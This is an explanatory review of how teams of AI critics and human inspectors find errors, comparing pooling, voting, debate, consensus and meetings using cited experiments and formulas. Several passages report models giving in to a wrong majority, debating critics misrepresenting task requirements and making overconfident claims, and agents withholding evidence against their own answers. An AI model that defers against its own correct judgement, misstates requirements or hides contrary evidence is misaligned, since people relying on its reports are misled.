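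In 17 of the 28 false alarms that Haiku's agents raised, the quoted sentence did contain an error, but it fell under another agent's requirement. A person who followed up the finding would probably have noticed the error. Without these cases, dividing the work no longer increased Haiku's false alarms, though it still increased Sonnet's and those of the smaller Qwen model.

These results depend partly on the prompt, which told the agents to decide each requirement once and not return to it. When Liu dropped that instruction for 100 of the memos, dividing the work added even more false alarms with all four models, and it no longer helped the larger Qwen model catch noticeably more errors.

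A filter can undo the increase in false alarms. Liu cites a study of Dude, a system that looks for mismatches between research papers and their code. Without a filter, its team of agents raised the catch rate from 58.7 to 75 percent but lowered precision from 91.5 to 74.2 percent. Adding a filter restored precision. Liu also cites Chen and colleagues, who found that two debate methods mostly raised precision and lowered the catch rate, much as meetings do for people.

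### Voting on repeated reviews

The last two columns of Liu's table compare a plain pool with a vote. The pool flags an item if any of the three reviews flagged it, and the vote flags it only if at least two did. Liu hadn't planned the any-of-three comparison in advance and calls it exploratory, so other experiments need to confirm it. The Qwen models ran with more randomness in these repeated reviews than in the other setups, so the Claude results are easier to interpret.

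With all four models, the pool caught more errors than the divided agents. Its balanced accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher with Haiku and 1.1 points higher with Sonnet. It used about three times as much text as a single review, while the divided agents used a little over twice as much.

The vote worked well for Haiku because its reviews rarely shared a false alarm. The three reviews wrongly flagged 1.1, 1.3 and 0.8 percent of the correct items. The pool's rate was 2.9 percent, close to the 3.2 percent it would have been if no two reviews had flagged the same correct item. Requiring at least two reviews to flag an item removed about 90 percent of the pool's false alarms and lost about 9 percent of its true errors.

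The smaller Qwen model repeated its mistakes more often, and requiring two flags left 40 percent of the pool's false alarms in place. A vote can't remove a false alarm that the model raises nearly every time. Some of those that remained probably came from a misunderstanding that Liu found in this model's other reviews, where it treated correct figures as wrong because they were rounded. The model flagged more than half of the correct items of that type.

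Whether to vote also depends on how common errors are. In Liu's memos, 37 percent of the items had an error. Among the items that only one of Haiku's three reviews flagged, about 57 were true errors and 30 were false alarms, so a lone flag had about a two-in-three chance of being right. If only 2 percent of items contained an error and the model performed the same way, lone flags in 10,000 items would include about 17 true errors and 255 false alarms, and the chance of being right would fall to about 6 percent. Those flags would be worth reporting only if missing an error were more than about 15 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

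Liu compared the total loss from misses and false alarms at the same error rate. The two-of-three vote had the lowest loss as long as a miss counted as less than roughly 15 to 55 false alarms, depending on the model. If misses counted for more than that, the plain pool had the lowest loss. Dividing the work among three agents never had the lowest loss.

### A flaw that more than 80 agents endorsed

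Voting and discussion both fail when all the critics make the same mistake. Agarwal used teams of AI agents to look for flaws in security software, compilers and technical standards. In the first attempt on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, more than 80 agents confirmed a security flaw that did not exist. They included all ten agents assigned to review it.

Another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, then compiled the software and tested it. One test showed that the software didn't behave as the supposed flaw required. The other agents had all made the same mistaken assumption about how the program handled certain inputs, so adding more reviewers of the same kind would probably not have helped. Agarwal cites research by Kim and colleagues in which two language models agreed about 60 percent of the time when both were wrong.

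The agents also made the opposite mistake, unanimously rejecting a real flaw in another program because they thought that triggering it would take an impractically large file. Agarwal had an agent look for an easier way, and it found one that needed only a tiny file. The flaw received an official identifier.

After the OpenSSL mistake, Agarwal made testing a standard part of the procedure. Some agents argued for each suspected flaw while others tried to refute it. The suspected flaws that survived went on to a practical test and a critic from a different model family. Over the whole project, this filtering removed about 79 percent of roughly 171 suspected flaws. The remaining reports led to several confirmed flaws and accepted repairs. But Agarwal didn't measure how many true flaws the agents had rejected, so the 79 percent figure doesn't show how good the filter was. One person ran the project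 and changed the procedure along the way, which also makes it hard to tell which step helped most.

A test can be wrong too. In one case, the test program detected the result of its own calculation and wrongly reported it as a leak from the software. Agarwal then added a rule that a test must measure the software's behaviour rather than its own.

Language models may also be too agreeable to filter well by opinion alone. Agarwal reports that Jain and colleagues found that models acting as judges accepted 96 percent of valid items but recognised fewer than 25 percent of invalid ones. Given 100 false alarms and 40 true errors, such a judge would remove fewer than 25 false alarms and lose 1.6 true errors. That ratio is at best slightly better than the average student team's in Vienna. Jain and colleagues tried letting any four of 14 judges reject an item. This counteracts the judges' agreeableness,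 but it also lets a mistaken minority reject a true error.

### Choosing between a test, a vote and a discussion

A test is usually the best filter for a finding that somebody can check by running a program or recalculating a number. How often to use it depends on its cost. If p is the probability that the finding is correct, c is the cost of reporting a false finding, and m is the cost of missing a real error, then reporting without a test has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c, and dropping the finding has an expected cost of p × m. A fully reliable test is worth running if it costs less than the smaller of the two.

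Suppose a false alarm wastes ten minutes and a miss wastes 140. If a finding has a 20 percent chance of being true, reporting it wastes eight minutes on average and dropping it wastes 28, so it is worth spending up to eight minutes on a test. At a 2 percent chance, dropping the finding wastes only 2.8 minutes on average, so a test that takes longer than that isn't worth running. Testing is most worthwhile when neither reporting nor dropping a finding is clearly right.

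Many findings, such as a claim that a requirement is ambiguous, have no such test. Voting is a simple way to filter these if the critics tend to make different mistakes, but every critic has to judge every finding. Liu's models did this because they gave a verdict on each requirement in each review. In an open-ended search, a critic that doesn't mention an error may never have considered it, so its silence shouldn't count as a vote against the finding. The critics should see the merged list and rate each item, as the Vienna students did.

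Discussion makes most sense when votes on a finding are split, particularly if one critic can point to something that the others overlooked and can check for themselves. In Vienna, discussion added 20 minutes to the 80 spent on rating and did not clearly improve on a threshold. It may be riskier for AI critics, since a model that is right but alone often gives in to the majority. Critics don't need to reach a consensus to decide whether to report a finding. A finding with a 10 percent chance of being true is worth reporting if missing a real error does more harm than nine false alarms.

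## How the rules of discussion change the result

Critics who disagree about an error can try to win the argument, reach agreement, or supply whatever evidence is missing. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), Chen, Niu and colleagues compared these three approaches in discussions between language models. Unlike most studies of AI debate, theirs had the models look for errors in other models' work.

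### Three sets of instructions

Two critics examine a response that a language model wrote, and the verdict is either "error" or "no error". The three protocols work as follows:

- **Compete.** Each critic receives one of the two verdicts and tries to convince a judge, which is also a language model.
- **Agree.** The critics read each other's answers and revise their own until they reach a consensus.
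- **Collaborate.** Each critic still defends one verdict before a judge, but the prompt makes finding the truth their shared goal. A critic has to point out what the other missed, accept its correct points, name one way its own argument could be wrong, and state its confidence. It also has to quote the source text. A program labels a quotation as verified if the words match exactly, though this doesn't show that the quotation supports the critic's claim.

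### How competition and consensus waste information

Chen and colleagues use a simple model of how a judge learns from a discussion. An ideal judge starts with the critics' first verdicts and reasoning, and updates the odds of an error after each message:

new odds = old odds × P(message if there is an error) / P(message if there is none)

Suppose the judge puts the probability of an error at 50 percent, and a critic then quotes a requirement that the response seems to break. If critics produce such quotations nine times as often when the error is real as when it isn't, the odds of an error rise to nine to one, or 90 percent. But a critic whose only goal is to win will look for a damaging quotation whether or not there is an error. If it finds equally convincing ones just as often in both cases, the quotation is not evidence of an error, and the probability stays at 50 percent.

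In what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, the judge ignores the critics' messages because they contain no information, and the critics have no reason to send better ones because the judge ignores them. Chen and colleagues show that competitive debate always has an equilibrium like this, so competition can't guarantee that a judge will do better with a debate than without one.

When two critics seek consensus, only the points that both accept are kept. An error that only one of them notices may be dropped, much as it is when a model defers to a majority. An ideal judge could never do worse by reading the whole discussion instead of just the agreed points, and it would do better whenever the omitted points would have changed its verdict.

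In the collaborative protocol, each critic is supposed to give the judge as much information about the truth as possible. An ideal judge makes fewer mistakes when it receives useful information, so Chen and colleagues rank collaboration first, consensus second and competition last.

The ranking depends heavily on its assumptions. An ideal judge knows how much weight each message deserves, so competition between debaters might not help it but can't harm it. If competition makes a real judge worse, the judge must be believing misleading messages.

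The result for collaboration also assumes that the critics already aim at the truth. Prompting them to do so doesn't guarantee that they will, and Chen and colleagues still saw some overconfident claims from collaborating critics.

The ranking is also an uneven comparison, because it rates competition by the equilibrium that is worst for the judge but consensus and collaboration by the best. Competitive debate can have informative equilibria too, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments found settings where it helped the judge. Only experiments can show which protocol works better in practice.

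### Scores for detecting errors

The experiments used ReaLMistake, a benchmark that includes 420 responses from a 2023 version of GPT-4, 140 for each of three tasks. The tasks were writing a mathematics problem that met a list of requirements, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question was answerable. About 62 percent of the responses contain an error.

Chen and colleagues scored the critics with F2, which combines precision and catch rate but gives more weight to the catch rate. If T is the number of errors caught, M the number missed and A the number of false alarms, then

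F2 = 5T / (5T + 4M + A)

so a miss counts four times as much as a false alarm in the denominator. The scores below are out of 100.

GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B have similar scores when they work alone. Over ten runs with different random seeds, together they scored 2.6 points higher than the better critic alone, and 2.1 points higher when they swapped roles. Both results come from the same pair of models, so the second adds little independent support. An earlier version of the paper reported larger gains, about four points for both role assignments, from single runs.

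Results were weaker when the critics were less evenly matched. Of two pairs that included Mistral-Small, one scored 1.5 points below its better critic and the other 2.5 points above.

Competition did much worse, scoring 14 to 45 points below the better critic for four of the six pairs. Chen and colleagues found that competing critics often misrepresented the task's requirements or made overconfident claims. The choice of judge also made a large difference when GPT-4o-mini and Llama competed, with a single-run score of 57.3 when GPT-4o-mini judged and 80.2 when Llama did. Changing the judge made almost no difference when they collaborated.

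Consensus scored below the better critic on average. Chen and colleagues report that it helped when the critics were similar in ability, but a strong critic paired with a weak one often gave up correct verdicts. The evidence for similar critics is mixed, because in a separate test in the same paper, GPT-4o-mini and Llama scored 75.4 by consensus, well below what either scored alone.

The checked quotations in the collaborative prompt seem to matter little. Removing them lowered the single-run score from 86.3 to 86.2. Also removing the confidence statements and the search for weaknesses in one's own argument lowered it to 85.6. On the answerability task, removing all three raised the score from 79.7 to 82.8. These results therefore don't show that checked quotations explain why collaboration succeeded. The general instruction to cooperate may matter more.

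### A critic that flags everything

A critic that flags every response catches all the errors, and its precision equals the share of responses that contain one. If that share is p, its F2 is

5p / (4p + 1)

The benchmark's error rates are 62.1, 62.9 and 62.1 percent, so a critic that flagged every response would average an F2 of 89.2. That is higher than any AI critic or team averaged in the study, and about the same as the human score of 89.4. A team could therefore raise its F2 by flagging more responses, without getting better at recognising errors.

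The single-run results show how much this matters. Chen and colleagues report both F2 and F1, which weights precision and catch rate equally. These two scores and the number of errors in the benchmark determine how many errors and correct responses each team flagged. The table gives these counts for GPT-4o-mini and Llama, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Each task has 87 responses with errors and 53 without.

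| | Mathematics: errors caught | Mathematics: false alarms | Answerability: errors caught | Answerability: false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 85 | 44 | 68 | 39 |
| Llama alone | 86 | 44 | 62 | 33 |
| Vote, with ties broken at random | 85 | 45 | 65 | 37 |
| Competition | 57 | 27 | 34 | 14 |
| Collaboration | 87 | 48 | 78 | 42 |
| Flagging everything | 87 | 53 | 87 | 53 |

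On the mathematics problems, the collaborating critics flagged all 87 incorrect responses, but also 48 of the 53 correct ones. Llama alone gave fewer wrong verdicts (45) but had a slightly lower F2 score.

On the answerability task, collaboration caught ten more errors than GPT-4o-mini alone and raised three more false alarms. Much of this improvement could come from flagging more responses. GPT-4o-mini had passed only 33 responses, and 19 of them contained errors, so flagging 13 of the 33 at random would have caught seven or eight more errors on average.

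Two models trained to reason at length, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, provide stronger evidence for collaboration. Alone, QwQ-32B caught 76 of the mathematics errors with 17 false alarms, and DeepSeek-R1 caught 74 with 15. Together they caught 82 with 17 false alarms. On the answerability task, they caught 46 and 47 errors alone and 58 together, while false alarms rose from 16 and 17 to 20. Together, the models were better at telling errors from correct responses, and they were far from flagging everything. These figures come from a single run of one pair, so the test is worth repeating.

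Critics can also flag a faulty response for the wrong reason. When Llama and DeepSeek-R1 collaborated on the mathematics problems, they flagged 84 of the 87 responses with errors. But Chen and colleagues found that the discussions identified the same mistakes as the human annotators in only 29 to 58 percent of cases, depending on the type of mistake. This was at least as good as either critic alone for every type, but someone who needs to fix the error would get much less help than they might expect from the catch rate.

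### The missing comparison with a pool

The vote in the table is a weak baseline because Chen and colleagues broke ties at random, and with two critics every disagreement is a tie. Such a vote keeps every error that both critics found and, on average, half of those that only one found. Its expected total is therefore the average of the two critics' totals, so it can beat the better critic only by luck. On the answerability task, the critics caught 68 and 62 errors and the vote caught 65.

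A pool would flag a response if either critic flagged it. Chen and colleagues don't compare discussion with such a pool, though they could do so using the critics' first verdicts. Their description of the collaborative protocol suggests that discussion would find no more errors than the pool. The critics discuss a response only if their first verdicts differ, and when they agree, their verdict stands. An error that both missed therefore stays missed, so discussion can't produce a meeting gain. The critics can only decide whether to keep a finding that only one of them made.

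If the experiments followed this procedure, a pool would have caught at least as many errors as collaboration did and raised at least as many false alarms. On the answerability task, it would have caught 78 to 87 errors and raised 42 to 53 false alarms. Its F2 would have been between 81 and 91, so it could have done slightly worse than collaboration, which scored 83, or much better.

Competing critics evidently debated even when they already agreed. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini and Llama caught 85 and 86 of the 87 errors when working alone, so they must have had at least 84 in common. After they competed, the judge reported only 57, so the debates lost at least 27 errors that both critics had found. Each critic had to defend its assigned verdict, so when both had found an error, one of them had to argue against its own finding. Some of the difference between competition and collaboration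 may come from reopening settled questions, rather than from the goal of winning.

Collaborating critics may not always have left their agreements alone, either. When both critics were copies of GPT-4o-mini, collaboration scored 80.9, while the single model scored 82.2. The copies should rarely disagree at the settings used, so a procedure that skipped agreements should have left the score almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues take this result as a reason to use different models.

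If a judge always believed whichever of two critics was right, it would give an estimated 18 to 77 percent fewer wrong verdicts than the better critic alone, depending on the models and the task. Even a partner that tossed a coin would be right in about half of the cases the better critic got wrong, so the same judge could use it to cut wrong verdicts by about 50 percent. The difficulty is knowing which critic to believe. On the answerability task, GPT-4o-mini and Llama each gave 58 wrong verdicts alone and 51 after collaborating, a reduction of 12 percent.

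### Comparisons with equal budgets

A discussion uses more computing power than a single review, so Chen and colleagues also compared protocols given equal computing power. They conclude that collaboration beats a single model that answers repeatedly and takes a vote among its answers, but their results for two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, are less consistent.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, repeated answers from Qwen were slightly more accurate than collaboration at every budget. On the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen solved four with 4, 8 or 16 model calls. Collaboration solved three with 4 or 8 calls and six with 16, but a difference of two problems could easily be due to chance.

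The largest difference came from a test of harmful requests. With eight calls, they succeeded 31.7 percent of the time against Qwen alone and 0.3 percent against the collaborating models. A team that refused every request would get a perfect score, so this test has the same weakness as F2 on a benchmark full of errors.

For critics, it also matters how the repeated reviews are combined. Because F2 rewards a high catch rate, pooling the reviews would set a harder baseline to beat than taking a vote among them.

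The models are also old. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ from early 2025. Newer critics may better resist misleading arguments, or may catch so many errors alone that discussion adds less.

### Copies of a newer model with different roles

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.5 Chat. Three copies of the model judged whether a source supported a claim. One played a skeptic who looked for unsupported statements, one an advocate who accepted reasonable paraphrases, and one an expert who checked details such as names and quantities. Each gave a verdict alone, then read the others' arguments and could revise its own. Fixed rules, mainly majority vote, then combined the verdicts.

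Across six benchmarks with 1,950 examples in total, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 percentage points above a single critic's to 4.4 points below. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Unsupported claims recognised | Supported claims accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VitaminC (slightly edited Wikipedia facts) | +8.5 | −1.1 | +18.0 |
| Composed (four Wikipedia claims at once) | +2.0 | +0.3 | +3.6 |
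| RAGTruth (answers drawn from documents) | +2.0 | +10.7 | −6.7 |
| HaluEval (answers to questions) | +0.5 | −1.3 | +2.4 |
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | −2.0 | +4.1 | −8.0 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | −4.4 | −1.7 | −7.1 |

The differences for RAGTruth, HaluEval and WiCE could be due to chance. More importantly, the single critic was GPT-5 mini, a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discussion. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single critic instead, the difference on VitaminC changed from +8.5 to −1.3 points.

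An unsupported claim counts as an error, so the two right-hand columns show the catch rate and the effect on correct material. On RAGTruth, the panel caught more errors but rejected more supported claims. On VitaminC, it accepted many more supported claims and caught about as many errors. Ji concludes that such panels mostly become more or less willing to reject a claim, rather than finding new evidence. Whether that helps depends on whether the single critic tends to miss errors or reject supported claims.

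The copies' second-round responses fit this explanation. Ji measured how far their meaning was from anything in the first round, and the median distance was small, at 0.07. Small additions can still matter. On WiCE, copies that could see the earlier discussion were right 83.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.8 percent for copies that couldn't. Both groups used the same model, so this is stronger evidence than the GPT-5 mini comparison that the discussion helped. But the history also included each copy's own earlier reasoning, so some of the gain may come from copies reviewing their own work.

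Ji also tried to improve the rules by having a program rewrite the role prompts based on the panel's failures. One new prompt for the skeptic raised accuracy by 5.8 points on 120 test examples and by 5.0 points in a repeat. Because this prompt was the best of seven alternatives, the first gain could be partly luck. The panel got the same 49 examples wrong under every set of prompts. Better instructions may change how the copies judge borderline cases, but all three still have the same weaknesses and read the same evidence.

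Speaking order made a difference of up to eight points on SciFact and four points or less on the other benchmarks. Panels tended to reject more claims if the skeptic spoke first and accept more if the advocate did. Having critics submit their first findings at the same time would at least keep the first speaker from influencing those findings.

### Telling models that only correctness counts

Collaboration relies on critics putting accuracy ahead of winning or agreement. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested a simple way to encourage this. They ran debates within ten teams of three, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with some teams including copies of the same model. The models answered questions about common sense, academic subjects and school mathematics, then read one another's reasoning and revised their answers over two rounds. A majority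 vote decided the final answer.

Debate was less accurate than a vote on the first answers in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common sense. Many of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The largest drop was from 40 to 28 percent, for a team of one Llama and two Mistral models answering academic questions. The largest gain was 5.6 percentage points, on the same questions, for a team with one of each model.

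Models that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no teammate agreed with it. The original prompt told them to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice", which may have encouraged them to defer to their teammates.

Wynn and colleagues therefore wrote a new prompt that offered models a reward of one for each correct answer and zero otherwise, and told them to maximise it. This didn't significantly reduce harmful changes, and in many cases the number rose. Giving models the goal of being right evidently isn't enough to make them behave like the truth-seeking critics in Chen and colleagues' theory. A model with that goal may still agree with its teammates if it treats their answers as more likely to be correct than its own.

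Chen and colleagues' collaborative prompt also gives critics specific tasks, such as running certain checks against both sides of the argument. Their protocol leaves the decision to a judge, so a critic's finding can survive without majority support. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so they don't show which of these differences matters. An experiment could test the effect of the judge by keeping the same critics and transcripts and changing only whether a judge or a majority decides.

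### Software that changed the rules for human teams

Starting in the 1990s, researchers also tested different rules for human inspection meetings, using group-support software that lets members type their findings into a shared list. In *Improving Software Inspections with Group Process Support*, the student groups that did best used such software.

Groups that spoke aloud but wrote their findings on large sheets of paper reported about as little sidetracking as groups that typed. A shared list may help a team stay on task even without the software. The ordinary groups, which had neither the list nor the software, reported more synergy than the groups that typed but found fewer errors, so how productive a discussion feels is a poor measure of how many errors it finds.

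One benefit of speaking was that people sometimes asked why a finding counted as an error, while those who typed rarely asked for clarification. Members of the ordinary groups were also more willing to accept the final list. AI critics that only add to a shared list could also leave findings unquestioned, so it may help to let them question a finding without requiring them to agree on it.

Meeting software also seemed to help in companies. *Supporting Inspections with an Electronic Meeting System* (Van Genuchten, Cornelissen and Van Dijk, 1997) studied 14 inspections at Philips Medical Systems and the software company Baan. The electronic meetings contributed much more to the overall result than meetings did in traditional inspections. *Using group support systems for software inspections* (Van Genuchten, 2001) compared 87 inspections at Baan that used the software with 102 that didn't. Inspectors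 who used it found up to 40 percent more major errors, both per thousand lines of code and per hour of work.

That benefit disappeared when teams rushed their preparation and didn't follow the procedure properly. *Increasing inspection efficiency through group support systems* (Rodgers, Dean and Nunamaker, 2004) attributes most of the improvement to people paying more attention to finding errors and keeping closer to the recommended reading speed. People prepare alone, so some of the improvement may come from better private reading rather than better meetings.

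A controlled experiment found no clear advantage in using group support software instead of a person to guide error-detection meetings. In *Using GSSs to support error detection in software specifications*, Vermunt, Smits and colleagues (1998) had 24 students and 24 managers search a four-page document alone for an hour. Each found between 12 and 40 errors. They then met in groups of three, with eight groups using the software and eight guided by a person. The meetings turned up only three to nine new errors, and the two kinds of group didn't differ significantly. With so few groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

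Software can also hide who made a finding. Vitharana and Ramamurthy (2003), in *Computer-mediated group support, anonymity, and the software inspection process*, planted errors in two programs. In the more complex program, anonymous teams caught more of the errors than identified teams did, in about the same time. People may be more willing to criticise a colleague's work anonymously. This concern applies less to language models, and when Ji hid the identities of the copies on three benchmarks, accuracy changed by no more than two points.

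Most of these studies compare one kind of meeting with another, so they show how to improve a meeting but not whether to hold one. Johnson and Tjahjono's experiment in Hawaii is an exception. It compared groups that met with groups that didn't, all using the same review software, and the groups that met had no clear advantage in finding errors.

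## Errors that need information from several critics

Some errors are mismatches between two parts of a work, and a critic that has read only one part can't detect them. Adding critics or having them look again won't help if none of them reads both parts. This is the strongest argument for meetings, because critics that have read different parts can compare what they read.

### Harmless facts that add up to an error

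Suppose one critic checks a function that returns an aircraft's height in metres. A second critic checks the code that takes this number and warns the pilot whenever the height falls below 500 feet. Each piece of code looks fine by itself. But at 400 metres, or about 1,300 feet, the function returns 400 and the pilot gets a false warning. Neither critic has an error to report, so pooling their critiques doesn't reveal the mistake.

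Asking the critics how likely an error is may not help either. In an example from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally common, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50 percent, whichever type it has seen. The agents therefore learn nothing from sharing their estimates and need to share the connector types to find out whether they match.

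Chu and Shen tested a version in which the product also had to meet the order's capacity and temperature requirements. A language model that read both agents' specifications judged all 60 test cases correctly. A formula that combined the agents' separate probability estimates got 44 right. Always answering that the product doesn't fit would do about as well, since 46 of the 64 possible combinations don't fit.

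A meeting has a special advantage only when the meaning of one observation depends on another. Separate estimates work well when each observation is informative by itself. In another of their tests, three agents each read an independent sensor that was right 70 percent of the time, and combining their probabilities gave exactly the right answer.

### Hidden profiles in human groups

Even if a group's members together have all the facts they need, someone still has to mention them. Stasser and Titus tested whether people do this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They had groups of four students choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each.

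In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of its good ones, with a different pair for each member. A therefore looked weak to each member, though it was the strongest based on everything the group had read. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

| What the members read | Groups | Share that chose A |
| --- | --- | --- |
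| Everything | 18 | 83% |
| Partial information that favoured B | 21 | 24% |
| Partial information that favoured B for two members and C for the other two | 17 | 12% |

The students knew that other members might have different information, but discussion didn't correct the misleading impression their partial information gave them. When that information favoured B, 25 percent of the students preferred A before the discussion and 20 percent afterwards. Seven groups with partial information chose A, and each had at least two members who preferred A from the start.

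Stasser and Titus explain this partly by how likely a fact is to be mentioned. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30 percent chance of mentioning it. A fact that all four members know then has a 76 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of coming up, while a fact that only one member knows has a 30 percent chance. The same formula gives a pool's catch rate, with errors in place of facts. People also tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer.

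Stasser and Titus inferred what the groups had discussed from what members remembered. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, examined the discussions of three-person groups choosing between two professors. The groups spent more time on information that everyone had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

Critics looking for errors don't have to talk each other out of a favourite candidate, which makes their task easier than the students'. However, it is harder for them to tell which facts to share. A student can tell that a good point about candidate A is relevant, but a critic has no obvious reason to mention that a function returns metres.

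### Hidden profiles among language models

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 hidden-profile tasks for teams of language models, a benchmark they call HiddenBench. In one task, four agents choose between three destinations in an emergency. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one thing that the others don't:

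- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together count against the bridge, and the last two count against the tunnel. North Hill, which also has a driveway, is the right choice. As with the metres and feet, the facts have to be combined. A truck on its way to a tunnel is a reason to avoid the tunnel only if you also know about the fire.

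GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks. Li and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80 percent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 percent of the time with partial facts before discussion. Across the 15 models they then tested, agents with partial facts were right 30.1 percent of the time on average after discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts. The best team, all copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 percent.

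Li and colleagues next changed the rules of discussion on 18 of the tasks.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and doubts before deciding | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent reveals all its facts in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the third procedure, each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. So the models could combine the facts once they had them, and the ordinary discussions failed mainly because agents didn't share them. On three of the tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised their accuracy only from 23 to 47 percent. Longer discussions didn't reliably help either. Accuracy was 23 percent after 15 rounds and 13 percent after 20.

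Agents can easily reveal everything they know when each has only a few facts. A critic that has read thousands of lines of code can't list every fact in them, so these high scores probably overstate how well the same procedure would work in a code review.

Newer models' accuracy also depends heavily on the rules of discussion. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) added a controller that watches for repetition, disagreement and hasty agreement, then chooses who speaks next and whether to ask that agent for new evidence, a clarification or a challenge to the leading answer. Averaged over 12 models, accuracy was 83 percent with the controller and 26 percent when agents took turns. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy rose from 43 to 100 percent. Every score with the controller is a multiple of 1/45, which suggests that Babu and colleagues left 20 of the 65 tasks out of those scores, so the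 comparison may not be exact. But the omission could not explain most of the difference.

Agents also have to say so when they disagree. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model what happens when a few agents are right and the majority is wrong. Let w be the chance that a dissenting agent publicly goes along with the majority, and a the chance that it then adopts the majority's answer as its own. Let γ be the net rate at which open disagreement leads agents to the correct answer. The correct minority grows if (1 − w) × γ is larger than w × a, which is the same as

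w < γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, a correct minority can win only if dissenting agents hide their disagreement less than 55 percent of the time. In experiments with nine models, instructions to answer honestly made agents hide disagreement less often and made discussion more useful. Reasoning models were fairly open about disagreeing, but they tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence against it. A critic that has decided its part of a program is correct might do the same.

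Training might help. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, rewarded three small models for sharing or requesting facts that would make the right answer look more likely to their teammates. The models trained on a simple game with a table of ratings, but all three then did better on seven other collaborative tasks, including HiddenBench.

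### Finding the facts as well as sharing them

HiddenBench gives each agent its facts in short sentences, but critics have to find the facts in a long document before they can combine them. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured both difficulties on tasks drawn from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For each task, they identified exactly the facts needed for the answer.

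Across eight models, spreading those facts over a team lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points compared with giving them all to one model. The rate fell by another 19.9 points when team members had to find the facts in source material. The single model received only the relevant facts, so these figures don't show that one model given all the source material would do better than a team.

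### A simulated team in a shared workspace

Extra critics can do harm even when nobody is missing any data. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) had an AI agent work on 38 archaeological data problems, either alone or with one or two simulated human colleagues. One colleague was told to focus on data analysis and the other on interpreting the question. DeepSeek V3.2 played the agent and both colleagues, and another model graded the final answers from 0 to 1.

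| Team | Ordinary workspace | With shared notes and approvals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent alone | 0.71 | – |
| Agent and data analyst | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Agent and both colleagues | 0.63 | 0.76 |

In the right-hand column, the team first wrote down who knew what, who was responsible for what and what evidence the answer would need. It also decided which actions needed a particular member's approval. The three-person team scored 0.69 with the notes alone and 0.64 with the approvals alone, so the two seemed to work best together.

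The transcripts suggest that approvals might matter because they put a check before the answer. In one task, the team had to find the century in which copper first peaked. The data analyst asked for broader evidence, but the agent kept to its own method and answered the 9th century BC instead of the 35th. When the same task required approvals, the analyst checked the work before the agent answered, and the agent revised its calculation. Critics at a meeting may likewise raise the right question without affecting the report.

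The standard errors are 0.05 to 0.07, so the three-person team with notes and approvals may not really be better than the agent alone. That team also sent three times as many messages as the ordinary three-person team. Because everyone worked on the same data, the study measures the drawbacks of coordination rather than the benefit of combining separate facts.

### How common these errors must be

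A meeting that finds errors by joining facts may still lose ordinary errors that critics had found alone. Whether it comes out ahead depends on four quantities:

- s is the share of all errors that need joined information.
- g is the meeting's catch rate on those errors.
- c is the pool's catch rate on ordinary errors.
- l is the share of the pool's ordinary errors that the meeting loses.

The pool catches (1 − s) × c of all the errors, since it can't catch the ones that need joined information. If the meeting makes no other gains, it catches (1 − s) × c × (1 − l) + s × g. The meeting therefore finds more errors when

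s × g > (1 − s) × c × l

Solving for s gives

s > c × l / (g + c × l)

With g = 0.4, c = 0.6 and l = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.06 / 0.46, so meeting finds more errors than pooling only if more than about 13 percent of the errors need information from several critics. The table shows how this threshold changes.

| | g | c | l | s must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting values | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 13% |
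| The meeting rarely joins the facts | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 38% |
| The meeting usually joins the facts | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 7% |
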